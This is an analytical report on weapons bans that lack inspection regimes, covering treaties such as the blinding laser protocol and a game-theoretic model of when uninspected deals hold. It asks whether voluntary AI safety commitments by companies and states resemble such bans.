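# Weapons Bans That Hold Without Inspection, and Whether AI Commitments Resemble Them

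## What a prohibition without inspection is, and how common it is

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that states develop, own or use. Some allow the parties or an international body to send inspectors, but many do not. A prohibition without inspection is a ban or limit whose parties have no agreed right to check each other's compliance on site. Some of these prohibitions have held for decades, while others collapsed in the first war that tested them.

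Some weapons bans without inspection have held, and others have failed. The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids its parties to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It has no inspectors, but *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a survey of weapons bans from antiquity onward, rates it a clear success. In 1907 states meeting at The Hague forbade the bombardment, "by whatever means", of undefended towns, villages and buildings. That rule had no inspectors either, and in the First World War all sides bombed each other's cities from airships and aeroplanes.

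Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models make public promises that outsiders mostly have no right to check, and states have made pledges about military AI on similar terms. These promises are worth little if rules need inspection to hold, but if rules hold for some other reason, one can ask whether that reason also applies to AI.

### Verification, detection and attribution

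In this report, verification means any agreed procedure that lets others check whether a party keeps a rule. Inspections are the best-known form, and others include audits and data exchanges. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), defines verification more broadly as gathering and analysing information to judge compliance, which includes spying. The narrower definition is more useful here because it separates what a party has agreed to show from what others can find out without its consent.

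The most demanding form of inspection is physical and permanent. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) recounts that for thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

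A party's own means of detection are the sources it can use without the other's cooperation, such as satellites, spies, leaks and public records. Diplomats call these "national technical means", which UNIDIR describes as a euphemism for every source of information a state has. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 relies on them alone. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein et al., 2026) reports that Washington and Moscow first discussed a ban on all nuclear tests but could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. They settled for banning only the tests that each could detect with its own instruments, which were those in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and left underground testing alone.

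Some treaties also protect this kind of monitoring. Leklem and Maheshwari found ten clauses that forbid interference with national technical means and seven that forbid concealment, all in treaties between two parties. States in larger agreements have had to monitor each other without that protection.

Detecting a violation does not always reveal who committed it. Establishing that is called attribution, and it can require a separate institution. In Syria, the Fact-Finding Mission of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) determines whether toxic chemicals were used as weapons, but its mandate does not include identifying the attacker. A different body, the Investigation and Identification Team, gathers evidence on who was responsible.

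Rules also differ in which stage of a weapon's life they cover. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, so the major powers could hold large stocks of gas in the Second World War without breaching it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 covers the earlier stages of development, production and stockpiling. The laser protocol covers use and transfer, so a state may build and store blinding lasers without violating it. Other agreements cap numbers or restrict exports. The stage affects what outsiders can notice, because use in war tends to leave victims and witnesses, while laboratory work and storage may leave neither.

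### How many agreements have no oversight

The Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University maintains a database of arms control agreements. Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, used it to sort 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight:

- Verified compliance: an independent body has rights of access and can confirm what states report.
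- Demonstrated compliance: states report on themselves, and nobody checks the reports.
- Consultation: parties can raise concerns with each other, but no binding procedure follows.
- None: the agreement provides for no oversight of any kind.

Nearly 40% of the agreements, or about fifty, have no oversight, which makes this the largest of the four groups.

The share without inspectors must be larger still, since self-reporting and consultation involve no inspection either. Leklem and Maheshwari found 99 verification mechanisms in the same database, in only 33 treaties. If both teams started from the same 128 agreements, about three quarters had no verification mechanism. New agreements with independent verification have also become rarer since the 1990s. Tefera and colleagues count 17 in that decade and none in the 2000s. Only two verified agreements date from the 2010s. One of them, New START,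 was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and it expired in February 2026 without a successor.

These figures were produced quickly, in a two-day online research sprint involving more than 20 teams, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data* page. The boundaries between the levels are also open to dispute. Tefera and colleagues list the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s among the achievements of independent inspection, whereas Mayhew and colleagues describe the first SALT agreement as verified only by national technical means. Even the inspectors at Votkinsk worked for one of the two parties, not for an independent body.

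A larger limitation is that the analysis counts agreements without recording which parties complied. It also gives an accord between two neighbours the same weight as a treaty that most of the world's states have joined. Tefera and colleagues call the absence of oversight a political choice "and a fragile one". It is fair to infer from such a high share that the absence is a political choice, but showing that it is fragile would require data on which agreements failed, which the analysis does not include.

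*Trust but Quantify*, by another team from the same sprint (Miars, Riley and colleagues), scored the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100 using six variables: the number of verification mechanisms, the depth of access, the independence of the inspectors, whether inspections start automatically, provisions on national technical means, and how many phases of the weapon's life the checks cover. The first two variables were given the most weight. START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, scored highest, at 58.7, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.8.

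Danger explains part of the variation. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones. But START I and the Biological Weapons Convention both concern weapons of mass destruction, and their scores differ by about 40 points. Miars and colleagues conclude that the politics of the negotiation explains such outliers better than the weapon's danger does. The United States and the Soviet Union each had reason to demand access and the power to insist on it, while talks among many states tended to produce weaker checks even for equally dangerous weapons. This reading is plausible, but the team didn't test it statistically because it had no measure of politics to compare with its measure of danger. The conclusion agrees with the older view in the UNIDIR handbook that the amount of verification depends on the political situation, existing trust,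 how likely cheating is and how much harm it would do.

A high score describes the verification mechanisms written into an agreement. It does not measure whether the parties follow through, and one early sign suggests that whether they do has little to do with the mechanisms. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Sánchez García, Silva and colleagues, 2026) compared the number of verification mechanisms in an agreement with the share of signatories that never ratified it, and found no statistically significant relationship. Ratification is only a first step towards compliance, so assessing compliance itself requires looking at what states did.

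### What became of agreements without inspectors

The most convenient record is an appendix to Scharre and Lamberth's survey, where they list historical attempts at arms control and assign an outcome to each. Eleven of the agreements that gave nobody a right of inspection appear below.

| Agreement | What it restricted | Outcome according to Scharre and Lamberth |
|---|---|---|
| Hague Declaration, 1899 | Use of expanding bullets | Successful in limiting battlefield use |
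| Hague Declaration, 1899 | Use of projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas | Failed in the First World War |
| Hague rules, 1907 | Bombardment of undefended cities | Failed |
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Use of chemical and bacteriological weapons | Largely successful in restraining battlefield use in the Second World War |
| London Naval Treaty, 1930, and London Protocol, 1936 | Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Failed; compliance collapsed in war |
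| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Deployment of missile defences | Successful during the Cold War, then collapsed |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons | Generally successful, with some exceptions |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, Protocol I, 1980 | Use of weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect | Successful |
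| Same convention, Protocol II, 1980 | Ways of using land mines | Unsuccessful |
| Same convention, Protocol III, 1980 | Ways of using incendiary weapons | Mixed |
| Same convention, Protocol IV, 1995 | Use and transfer of blinding lasers | Successful |

Five of the eleven prohibitions succeeded fully or mostly, four failed, and two fall in between. The last four rows are protocols to one convention, and none has a formal verification regime. Their outcomes still range from success to failure, so something other than the lack of inspection must explain the difference.

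The presence of inspectors does not determine whether a ban holds, either. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty relied entirely on each side's own means of detection, while the INF Treaty had resident inspectors at the factory gate and scored 53.7 on Miars and colleagues' scale. Scharre and Lamberth judge that both treaties succeeded during the Cold War and collapsed in a multipolar world.

The table omits two agreements that might seem to belong in it, because verification measures were available for both. Scharre and Lamberth list the 2002 Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty as having no formal verification, but Mayhew and colleagues note that both sides expected to use the measures already available under START I. For the Seabed Treaty of 1971, which keeps nuclear weapons off the ocean floor, Scharre and Lamberth mention only the right to complain to the UN Security Council. According to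 UNIDIR's handbook, the treaty also provides for a form of on-site inspection, which no party had used when the handbook was written. The Geneva Protocol stays in the table because its parties had no way to call for an investigation during the period the verdict covers. The UN General Assembly did not empower the Secretary-General to investigate alleged chemical attacks until the 1980s, and that arrangement is not legally binding.

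The same two authors reached the verdicts and proposed the factors meant to explain them, so the table is more a starting point than an independent test. There is also a selection effect, because states press hardest for inspection where they expect cheating and would suffer from it. The agreements they left uninspected were therefore probably easier to keep on average. The table supports the conclusion that a ban can hold without inspectors, but it doesn't show how much inspectors would have added to any of the eleven.

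States can still get information about compliance under a ban without inspectors. Scharre and Lamberth argue that the essential thing is that states can observe, by whatever means, whether a competitor is complying.

### Two traps in reading the record

Scharre and Lamberth count an agreement as successful when states hold back in developing, building, deploying or using a weapon. By that standard, a ban on a weapon nobody wanted counts as a success, even though states would have held back anyway. Protocol I is an example. A bullet that leaves glass in the body makes the wound harder to treat without doing more to put a soldier out of action, so an army that renounces such bullets gives up almost nothing. The protocol's clean record is therefore weak evidence of what rules can achieve.

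Better evidence comes from states that had a weapon and some use for it, but still held back. Gas in the Second World War is closer to that. Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas and used almost none of it on the battlefield. But Scharre and Lamberth add that these powers did not expect gas to change the outcome of the fighting, which makes the case somewhat weaker evidence.

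The other risk is mistaking an undetected violation for compliance. The Soviet Union was building a new, secret biological weapons programme when it joined the Biological Weapons Convention, and the programme ran into the 1990s. Without inspectors, "no violations" can only mean "no known violations", and how reassuring that is depends on how likely a violation was to be discovered.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance that a party is cheating. If outsiders would discover cheating nine times in ten, a record with no discoveries lowers that chance to about 4%. If they would discover it only one time in ten, the same record lowers it only to about 28%. A decade without discoveries is therefore much stronger evidence of compliance with a ban on using a weapon in the open than with a ban on developing one in a laboratory, where cheating is harder to detect.

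Both errors make uninspected bans look more successful than they were, so the successes in the table deserve more suspicion than the failures.

### Five features and three kinds of AI promise

Five features are candidates for explaining why some of these bans held:

- What the rule forbids is of low value to those who give it up.
- The weapon or act carries a stigma, meaning shame or loss of standing whether or not anyone retaliates.
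- Others can see a violation and attribute it.
- The parties practise reciprocity: each keeps the rule because the others do, and answers their violations in kind.
- The rule is clear, and few people are able to break it.

Most of these have a counterpart in Scharre and Lamberth, who weigh a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness and ask whether the rule is clear, whether states can comply, whether others can tell if they do, and how many states must cooperate. The 1907 rule shows why clarity matters. The scholar Adam Roberts observes that the word "undefended" has caused confusion in law and military practice since at least the late nineteenth century.

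Scharre and Lamberth found that the legal status of an arms control agreement had little or no bearing on its success, so treaties may be a useful guide even to promises that no law enforces. States have broken binding treaties in wartime and kept informal understandings for years. Leklem and Maheshwari raise a more serious difficulty in comparing AI with weapons: the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, while the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. A rule about AI often has to depend on a judgement of what a system can do, whereas a chemical weapons inspector can test for a substance.

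Three kinds of AI promises can be compared with the record of weapons bans. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, make voluntary commitments about their own conduct, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. They also restrict what customers, including armed forces, may do with their models. States issue political declarations on military AI, which are joint statements that create no legal duty.

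## When a promise that nobody inspects is worth keeping

A list of five features cannot show how much of one makes up for a lack of another. That takes a model of why anyone would keep a promise that nobody inspects, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers one. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, yet rivals who arm against each other could negotiate the same settlement without paying for the weapons. The usual explanation for why they seldom do is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman consider this incomplete, because a state could ease that fear by letting the other side inspect. Their model therefore treats openness to monitoring as a choice and gives the conditions under which a deal can work even if the state stays closed.

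### The condition for a deal without inspectors

Two states dispute something they can divide, such as territory or influence. One, the promiser, could arm, and its rival cannot inspect it. In each period the rival either offers a division or takes costly action, which may mean war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. If the promiser accepts the offer, it decides in secret whether to invest in arms. An attempt costs money and may fail. If it succeeds, the promiser reveals it at once so that it can bargain for more. If it fails, the rival may still detect the attempt by its own means.

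Under a deal, the promiser agrees not to arm and the rival offers it a better share in return. If the rival catches the promiser cheating, the deal ends and both go back to behaving as they would without one. Coe and Vaynman prove that such a deal exists if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The symbols have these meanings:

- δ is patience, meaning how much a gain in the next period is worth today, on a scale from 0 to 1.
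- λ is the chance per period that an attempt to arm succeeds.
- τ is the chance that the rival detects a failed attempt by its own means.
- S is the surplus, the value that the deal creates by sparing both sides the costs of arming and conflict.
- k is what one attempt costs the promiser.
- W is what the promiser can expect from then on once it is armed.
- V is what it can expect if the deal collapses before it is armed.

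The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which is the gain from being armed times the chance of success, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is the expected penalty. A cheat loses the surplus, S, if the attempt succeeds, since everyone then knows, or if it fails and the rival notices. S is the most the rival can offer as a reward for compliance, because a rival that gave away more would be better off with no deal.

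The condition doesn't depend on trust or goodwill, but it shows only that keeping the promise can be in the promiser's interest. The two sides may still fail to reach a deal, because a situation in which neither expects restraint from the other is also stable.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented, but the rules for working out each case come from the paper. Let δ be 0.95, so a dispute worth 1 per period is worth 20 over its whole future. Let λ and k both be 0.1. If the two sides fought today, the promiser would get 6, the rival would get 11.5, and fighting would destroy the remaining 2.5.

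The size of S depends on what would happen without a deal. Under the rule in Coe and Vaynman's appendix, the rival fights if its value from fighting, plus the least the promiser would accept in peace, exceeds what is left to divide after subtracting the cost of arming. Here the expected cost of arming is 0.69, which leaves 19.31.

In the first case, the weapon is powerful, with W at 14, and the promiser could expect 8.48 from arming in peace. Adding the rival's 11.5 gives 19.98, which is more than 19.31, so the rival would fight. A deal saves the 2.5 that fighting would destroy. The temptation is 0.95 × 0.1 × (14 − 6) − 0.1, or 0.66, and the penalty for exposure is 0.95 × 2.5, or about 2.38. The chance of exposure must therefore be at least 28% per period. Success accounts for 10 points of that, and the rival's own detection must account for the rest, so τ must be about 20%.

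If the weapon is weaker, with W at 8, the rival would rather tolerate the arming than fight. A deal then saves only the 0.69 that the promiser would have spent on arming, but the temptation to break it shrinks even more, to 0.09, so a detection chance of about 4% per period is enough. If W exceeds V by less than about 1.05, arming does not repay its cost, so nobody would arm even without a deal.

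| Value once armed (W) | What happens without a deal | Value if the deal collapses (V) | Surplus (S) | Temptation | Detection needed per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Nobody arms | 6 | None | None | No deal needed |
| 8 | The promiser arms and the rival tolerates it | 6 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 4% |
| 12 | The promiser arms and the rival tolerates it | 7.17 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 50% |
| 14 | The rival fights | 6 | 2.5 | 0.66 | 20% |

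Coe and Vaynman expect that the greater a weapon's impact, the more closely others must watch it. The results in the table mostly fit this, but a weapon worth 12 is harder to control than one worth 14. The rival would tolerate the weapon worth 12, so a promiser caught building it loses little and can go on arming unopposed. An uninspected ban may therefore be weakest when a weapon is useful enough to want but not alarming enough to make others react.

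Detection does not have to be close to certain in any of these cases. With a 20% chance of detection per period, a promiser that kept trying would be caught before it succeeded about 64% of the time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gets a similar result from a different model, in which two countries agree to pause developing advanced AI. With illustrative payoffs, a 32% chance of discovery in time to respond is enough to make a secret advance no better than compliance. A country that tried anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, so being safe from an opponent that is not deterred would require a much higher chance of detection.

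Gan also shows that a fixed rate of detection may not stay sufficient. As computing power grows during the pause, a lagging country that cheats needs less time to overtake the leader. In the example, that time falls from 12 months at the start to under 6 after two years. The rate of detection must then at least double to keep the same chance of discovering the cheating before the country overtakes the leader.

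### Why states refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman call the minimum chance of detection the transparency requirement. If a rival can't meet it by its own means, the promiser can make up the difference by admitting inspectors. If inspectors learned only whether the promiser was arming, some level of access would always make a deal possible, however great the temptation to arm.

But inspectors may also learn where a base is vulnerable or how few shells it has in store. A deal must therefore meet a second condition, the security requirement, which is that inspections must not reveal so much that the rival would do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the deal. If reassuring one side takes more access than the other can safely give, no deal is possible.

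Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq between the wars of 1991 and 2003. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office. That office was responsible for hiding the weapons programmes, but it also protected Saddam's life. At the time, the United States was supporting plots to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. Senior officials in Washington took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide.

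Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The Admiralty thought the shortage acceptable only as long as other countries did not know about it. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count in the dockyards.

The trade-off can ease when technology or procedures change. An American proposal of 1964 to freeze missile numbers failed because it needed inspections that neither side really wanted. By 1972 satellites could count launchers, and the first SALT agreement limited silos and submarines instead of missiles, which satellites could not reliably see. In the INF talks, the United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded it could not accept them on its own soil. The final treaty used a sensor at the factory gate that could recognise a banned missile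 without revealing the design of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman add that Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would have refused for itself, confident that Moscow would say no first. A state's offer of inspection is therefore poor evidence that it is willing to be inspected.

Politics also helps determine how much detection is enough. In early 1963, Moscow was offering three on-site inspections a year under a full nuclear test ban, while Washington wanted seven (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Each figure reflected how much doubt a government would accept, and neither came from seismologists.

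In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) looked for the trade-off across 24 military technologies. They asked how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian one, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. States almost never reached agreement when the two uses looked alike and the technology was widely integrated, as with drones and cyber weapons. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, but the technology is confined to few sites, so states could accept intensive inspections.

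Daley thinks AI computing falls between these types. A large data centre is as easy to spot as a missile silo, but the same chips may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces, and logs of their use could reveal the work of all three. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but that a narrower agreement on superintelligence could survive a less favourable trade-off.

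The historical evidence fits the theory well, though Coe and Vaynman chose the cases themselves, and Vaynman also co-wrote the study of 24 technologies. Coe and Vaynman claim that if there had been no risk to the regime's security, Iraq would have accepted full inspection and the 2003 war would not have happened, but this can't be tested. Both studies mainly explain which agreements states *made*. Using the same inequality to explain which uninspected bans states *kept* is reasonable, since a deal that fails it gives the promiser a reason to cheat, but this goes beyond what the cases establish.

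### Where the five features enter

When a weapon has little value, the gap between W and V is small. A state that renounces a weapon it hardly needs is little tempted to break its promise, and below a certain value it isn't tempted at all. But the weapon's value also affects how others respond, as the table shows.

Stigma can enter the model through k or S. Private shame, the reluctance of leaders or soldiers to do something they find abhorrent, raises k because they feel it on every attempt, whether or not anyone finds out. Public shame, a loss of standing that follows only on exposure, adds to S, so its effect is proportional to the chance of discovery. In the example with W at 14, private shame worth 0.2 lowers the detection needed from 20% to about 10%, while public shame worth 0.2 lowers it only to about 17%. Private shame of about 0.42 would remove the need to detect failed attempts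 altogether.

τ measures visibility, but it should also include attribution, since a rival can punish only a violator it can identify. If outsiders notice 40% of violations but can identify the violator in only half of those, τ is effectively 20%.

A state that breaks its promise stands to lose S because its rival would stop holding back. Coe and Vaynman's appendix extends the model to two states that can both arm. There the surplus has to outweigh the two states' temptations combined, after each is divided by that state's chance of being caught. If both faced the temptation of 0.66 from the example and the surplus stayed at 2.5, each would need about a 50% chance of detecting the other's cheating. But if one state were certain to be caught, a chance of about 32% of catching the other would be enough. An open society's transparency therefore makes a joint ban with a secretive one easier to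 sustain, even if the open society resents the imbalance.

τ matters more when the rule is clear, because a rival who sees exactly what happened may still be unable to show that it violated a vague rule. The number of people who can break the rule also matters, but the model leaves this out by assuming a single decision-maker on each side. If a thousand officers can each order a forbidden attack, keeping the rule has to be worthwhile for all of them, including one who is losing a battle and does not expect to be blamed.

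### What the model leaves out

The penalty is harder to direct at a violator when a treaty has more than two parties. Egel and Vaynman (2021) point out in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that members of a large treaty commit to general standards of behaviour rather than trading restraint with each other one by one. A state that catches one violator among a hundred members cannot easily resume arming against that member alone.

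The model is also about building weapons in peacetime, whereas many bans without inspectors restrict their use in war. Once two sides are fighting, the threat of conflict no longer deters them, so each can only threaten to retaliate in kind or escalate.

In the model, a state that complies never triggers an alarm. Coe and Vaynman accept that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain, because a state might be punished despite complying. If false alarms occurred in 5% of periods and each one ended the deal, the deal would last twenty periods on average.

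Real governments don't react so mechanically. The Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk in breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and as Egel and Vaynman note, the treaty survived and the two sides later negotiated new ones. Forgiveness protects agreements against mistakes, but a state that expects forgiveness has less to lose by cheating. Finally, the model's states calculate correctly and act as one. A ministry that hides a programme from its own diplomats, or a leader who misjudges how the rival will respond, can break a promise that was worth keeping by the inequality.

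### When the promiser is a company

A company that breaks its word can lose customers, and no state faces that threat in quite the same form. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, derived a market version of the inequality for firms that promise high quality in a world without courts. Such a firm keeps its promise if the future profits it would lose are worth more today than the one-time gain from cheating. At an interest rate of 5% per period, the firm earns more by staying honest as long as one period of cheating brings in less than 21 times the profit of one honest period. In a perfectly competitive market, however, price only just covers cost, so an honest firm has no future profits to lose and will cheat.

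The result assumes that customers discover the poor quality, identify the firm and tell everyone else. Safety promises by AI developers often don't meet these conditions. A customer may notice nothing if a developer skips a test for dangerous capabilities, and may even benefit from getting the model sooner. Much of the possible harm would fall on people who aren't customers.

Companies in one industry may also share a reputation, and then each can leave the work of protecting it to the others. After a leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical makers found that the public blamed the whole industry. In 1989 their trade association created Responsible Care, a code of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. Members graded their own progress, no outsider had to check it, and the association expelled nobody for falling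 short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members up to 1996, adjusting for each plant's size and products. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in some tests improved more slowly. They had also started out dirtier than other firms in their lines of business. The data explain only a small part of the differences between firms, and members may simply have reported their emissions more honestly. Even so, the study is a warning about uninspected promises whose main reward is a better public image. Competition law made matters worse, because it often limits how far companies may punish each other for breaking a joint agreement. Rival companies that respond to a violation together may end up in court, whereas states are free to do so.

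Staff can make up for some of this. They see what outsiders cannot, and a company has less power than a secretive state to keep them quiet. In the model's terms, an employee willing to speak out raises τ. Governments can strengthen the effect. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of the 2025 frontier AI law SB 53, forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) reports that the law also gives whistleblower rights to staff who handle safety risks, and sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators had cut that maximum from $10 million, exempted reasonable statements made in good faith, and dropped contractors from the whistleblower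 protections. For a company that spends far more than $1 million on training a single model, the fine adds little to the total penalty, and a greater chance of exposure probably matters more.

A regulator can also give an industry's own checks some force. King and Lenox report that the American nuclear industry's safety institute twice passed its assessments to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. But a government may also press a company to drop a promise it would otherwise have kept.

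A company can also avoid breaking its promise by rewriting it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that frontier developers revise their commitments unilaterally, and when one of them weakens its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow. The company publishes the change itself, so deterrence depends on the penalty rather than on detection. A state that openly leaves an arms treaty frees its rival to arm against it, while a developer that openly relaxes its framework frees its competitors to relax theirs. Any further penalty for the developer depends on what customers, staff and officials decide to withhold from it.

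## Weapons that cost little to give up

A state has little reason to cheat on a ban of a weapon it barely needs, so such a ban can survive even if others would seldom notice a violation. M. W. Royse, whom Crootof quotes in *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015), argued in 1928 that the more effective a weapon is, the less the rules of war generally restrict it. He noted that the Hague Conference had condemned "inefficient" expanding bullets and "perfectly useless" balloons but left high explosive shells, mines and torpedoes alone.

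If Royse was right, uninspected bans hold because states give up almost nothing by keeping them, so they offer little guidance on promises that are hard to keep. Two protocols to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, neither of which has inspectors, allow a rough test. Protocol IV, on blinding lasers, has held since 1995, while Protocol III, on incendiary weapons, has a mixed record.

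### Two lists of criteria

In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, Watts (2015) names six features that make a weapon easier or harder to regulate. He thinks effectiveness may be the most important. It can mean access (reaching enemies that other weapons cannot) or dominance (deciding a battle or a war). The others are novelty, deployment (how far armies have already adopted the weapon), medical compatibility (whether field hospitals can treat the wounds), disruptiveness (whether the weapon threatens the existing military or social order) and notoriety.

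Crootof lists eight traits of bans that states adopted and largely obeyed. Four concern the weapon: it causes unnecessary suffering, it strikes indiscriminately, it is ineffective, or armies can achieve the same purpose by other means. The other four are a clear and narrow prohibition, earlier rules on similar weapons, public concern, and commitment from enough states, including those that make or use the weapon. She finds that most failed bans concerned weapons that were extremely effective and could do something no other weapon could at the time. She names chemical weapons as an exception, because they have proved useful in many situations, and anti-personnel mines as a possible one.

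Scharre and Lamberth read both Watts and Crootof as treating effectiveness as arguably the most important factor. That is a fair reading of Watts, but Crootof expressly declines to weigh the traits she lists and calls states' commitment the best indicator of success. Later in 2015, in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, she merged her list with Watts's into twelve conditions. Ineffectiveness comes first and the existence of a substitute second, but she does not present the order as a ranking.

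Such lists can explain almost any outcome after the fact, because they have many criteria, no weights and only a dozen or so well-known bans to explain. Watts concedes that a weapon may score high on some features and low on others, which then have to be weighed against each other. State commitment also overlaps with the outcome it should predict, since a ban that the main military powers refuse to join has already partly failed. Effectiveness and the availability of a substitute are more useful, because researchers can look for evidence of both before they know how a ban turned out.

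### What the laser protocol forbids

The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* forbids the use of laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. It protects the naked eye and the eye behind ordinary glasses. The protocol defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and seriously disabling loss of vision, with acuity below 20/200 using both eyes. A person with 20/200 vision must stand 20 feet away to read what someone with normal sight can read from 200. When parties use other lasers, they must take all feasible precautions to avoid blinding anyone, including training their troops.

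The ban leaves many uses of lasers legal. Armies may keep the lasers that measure the distance to a target or guide a bomb onto it, and the ban does not cover blinding as a side effect of legitimate use. They may use dazzlers, which blind for a short time, as American troops in Iraq did in 2006 against drivers who ignored warnings at checkpoints. They may also use a laser to kill, and Crootof calls it "morally bizarre" to allow that while forbidding a laser that blinds.

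Delegates added the widest exception to the ban on blinding lasers, which covers lasers aimed at optical equipment, in the last week of talks. Peters (1996), who attended the negotiations for Human Rights Watch, explains in *Blinding Laser Weapons* that binoculars concentrate a beam, so the laser injures the eye behind them before it disables the optics. France and Germany wanted to outlaw blinding as a method of warfare, but the United States and Britain refused because they feared that soldiers who blinded someone by accident could face war crimes charges.

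Whether a laser is banned therefore depends on what it was built to do. A soldier blinded by a rangefinder is not evidence of a violation. The same is true, on its face, of a soldier blinded through binoculars by a weapon that its owner describes as anti-optical. Crootof wrote in November 2015 that no party had ever violated the protocol and no state had used a permanently blinding laser in armed conflict. Scharre and Lamberth found in 2022 that no military had fielded one, although many could have built one. The record is strong, but the ban's narrow definition makes it easier to achieve.

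### What the laser powers gave up

The ban on blinding lasers came before any army had adopted them, though armies had long been interested. Peters traces the American programmes to 1975 and 1976, when two defence companies won contracts to develop laser weapons for attack helicopters. Later programmes included Stingray, which was mounted on a vehicle, and three rival portable systems. Military studies described such lasers as "highly effective force multipliers". In 1988 the Army's lawyers concluded that blinding an enemy soldier with a laser did not cause unnecessary suffering and was therefore lawful.

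Other countries were interested in laser weapons too. In October and November 1989, there were four reported laser incidents between Soviet ships and American aircraft, one of which injured a crew member's eyes. In 1995 the Chinese state company Norinco offered a tripod-mounted laser, the ZM-87, at a weapons exhibition. In its sales literature, Norinco promised that the device could "injure or dizzy" the eyes.

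The United States resisted any restriction on blinding lasers until a few weeks before the ban. Sweden had proposed a ban during the talks on the original convention, but states rejected it, partly because they feared it would restrict their other military lasers. By early 1995 at least 25 governments supported a ban. That February President Clinton told members of Congress that negotiating one would distract from the more urgent problem of landmines. On 31 August the military ordered 50 portable laser weapons and 25 training units for $16.8 million, as part of a $275 million plan to buy about 2,500. The next day the Pentagon renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently. It cancelled the portable weapon on 5 October, and the conference adopted the protocol on 13 October.

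Peters gives several reasons why the military gave up blinding lasers so easily. By 1995 the United States had spent an estimated $400 million or more on research and testing over two decades, yet the armed forces had not fully fielded a single system. They had taken two Stingrays to the Gulf War and later dismantled them. The weapon needed a clear line of sight, and its operator could not easily tell whether the beam had hit anyone. Defense Secretary William Perry found little support for it among senior officers, and one of his officials said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding. Watts adds that a laser can reach only the targets that other direct-fire weapons can, although gravity and wind do not deflect it.

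American forces also stood to gain from a ban. The Marine Corps warned that marines who looked towards an enemy through binoculars or rangefinders now risked permanent blindness. The more an army depends on optics, the more it loses if everyone has a cheap laser, so the United States was probably better off with a ban than if both sides had the weapon.

Sources disagree about how much the Americans gave up. Watts thinks their systems were mainly meant to disable optical sensors, not eyes, and the Pentagon said the same of the weapon it cancelled. Peters calls this playing with words, since the effect on anyone looking through the sensor would be the same. But if the Pentagon's description was correct, the protocol would have allowed the weapon, so cancelling it went further than the protocol required.

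### Incendiary weapons

Incendiary weapons, such as napalm bombs and flamethrowers, set fires or burn people. Britain proposed outlawing them at the disarmament conference of 1932–34, reportedly with the support of every state present, but the conference failed and the ban was not adopted. In 1945, American and British fire raids killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo and 25,000 in Dresden. After napalm was used in later wars, many states sought a ban again in the 1970s but settled for limits on use, which became Protocol III.

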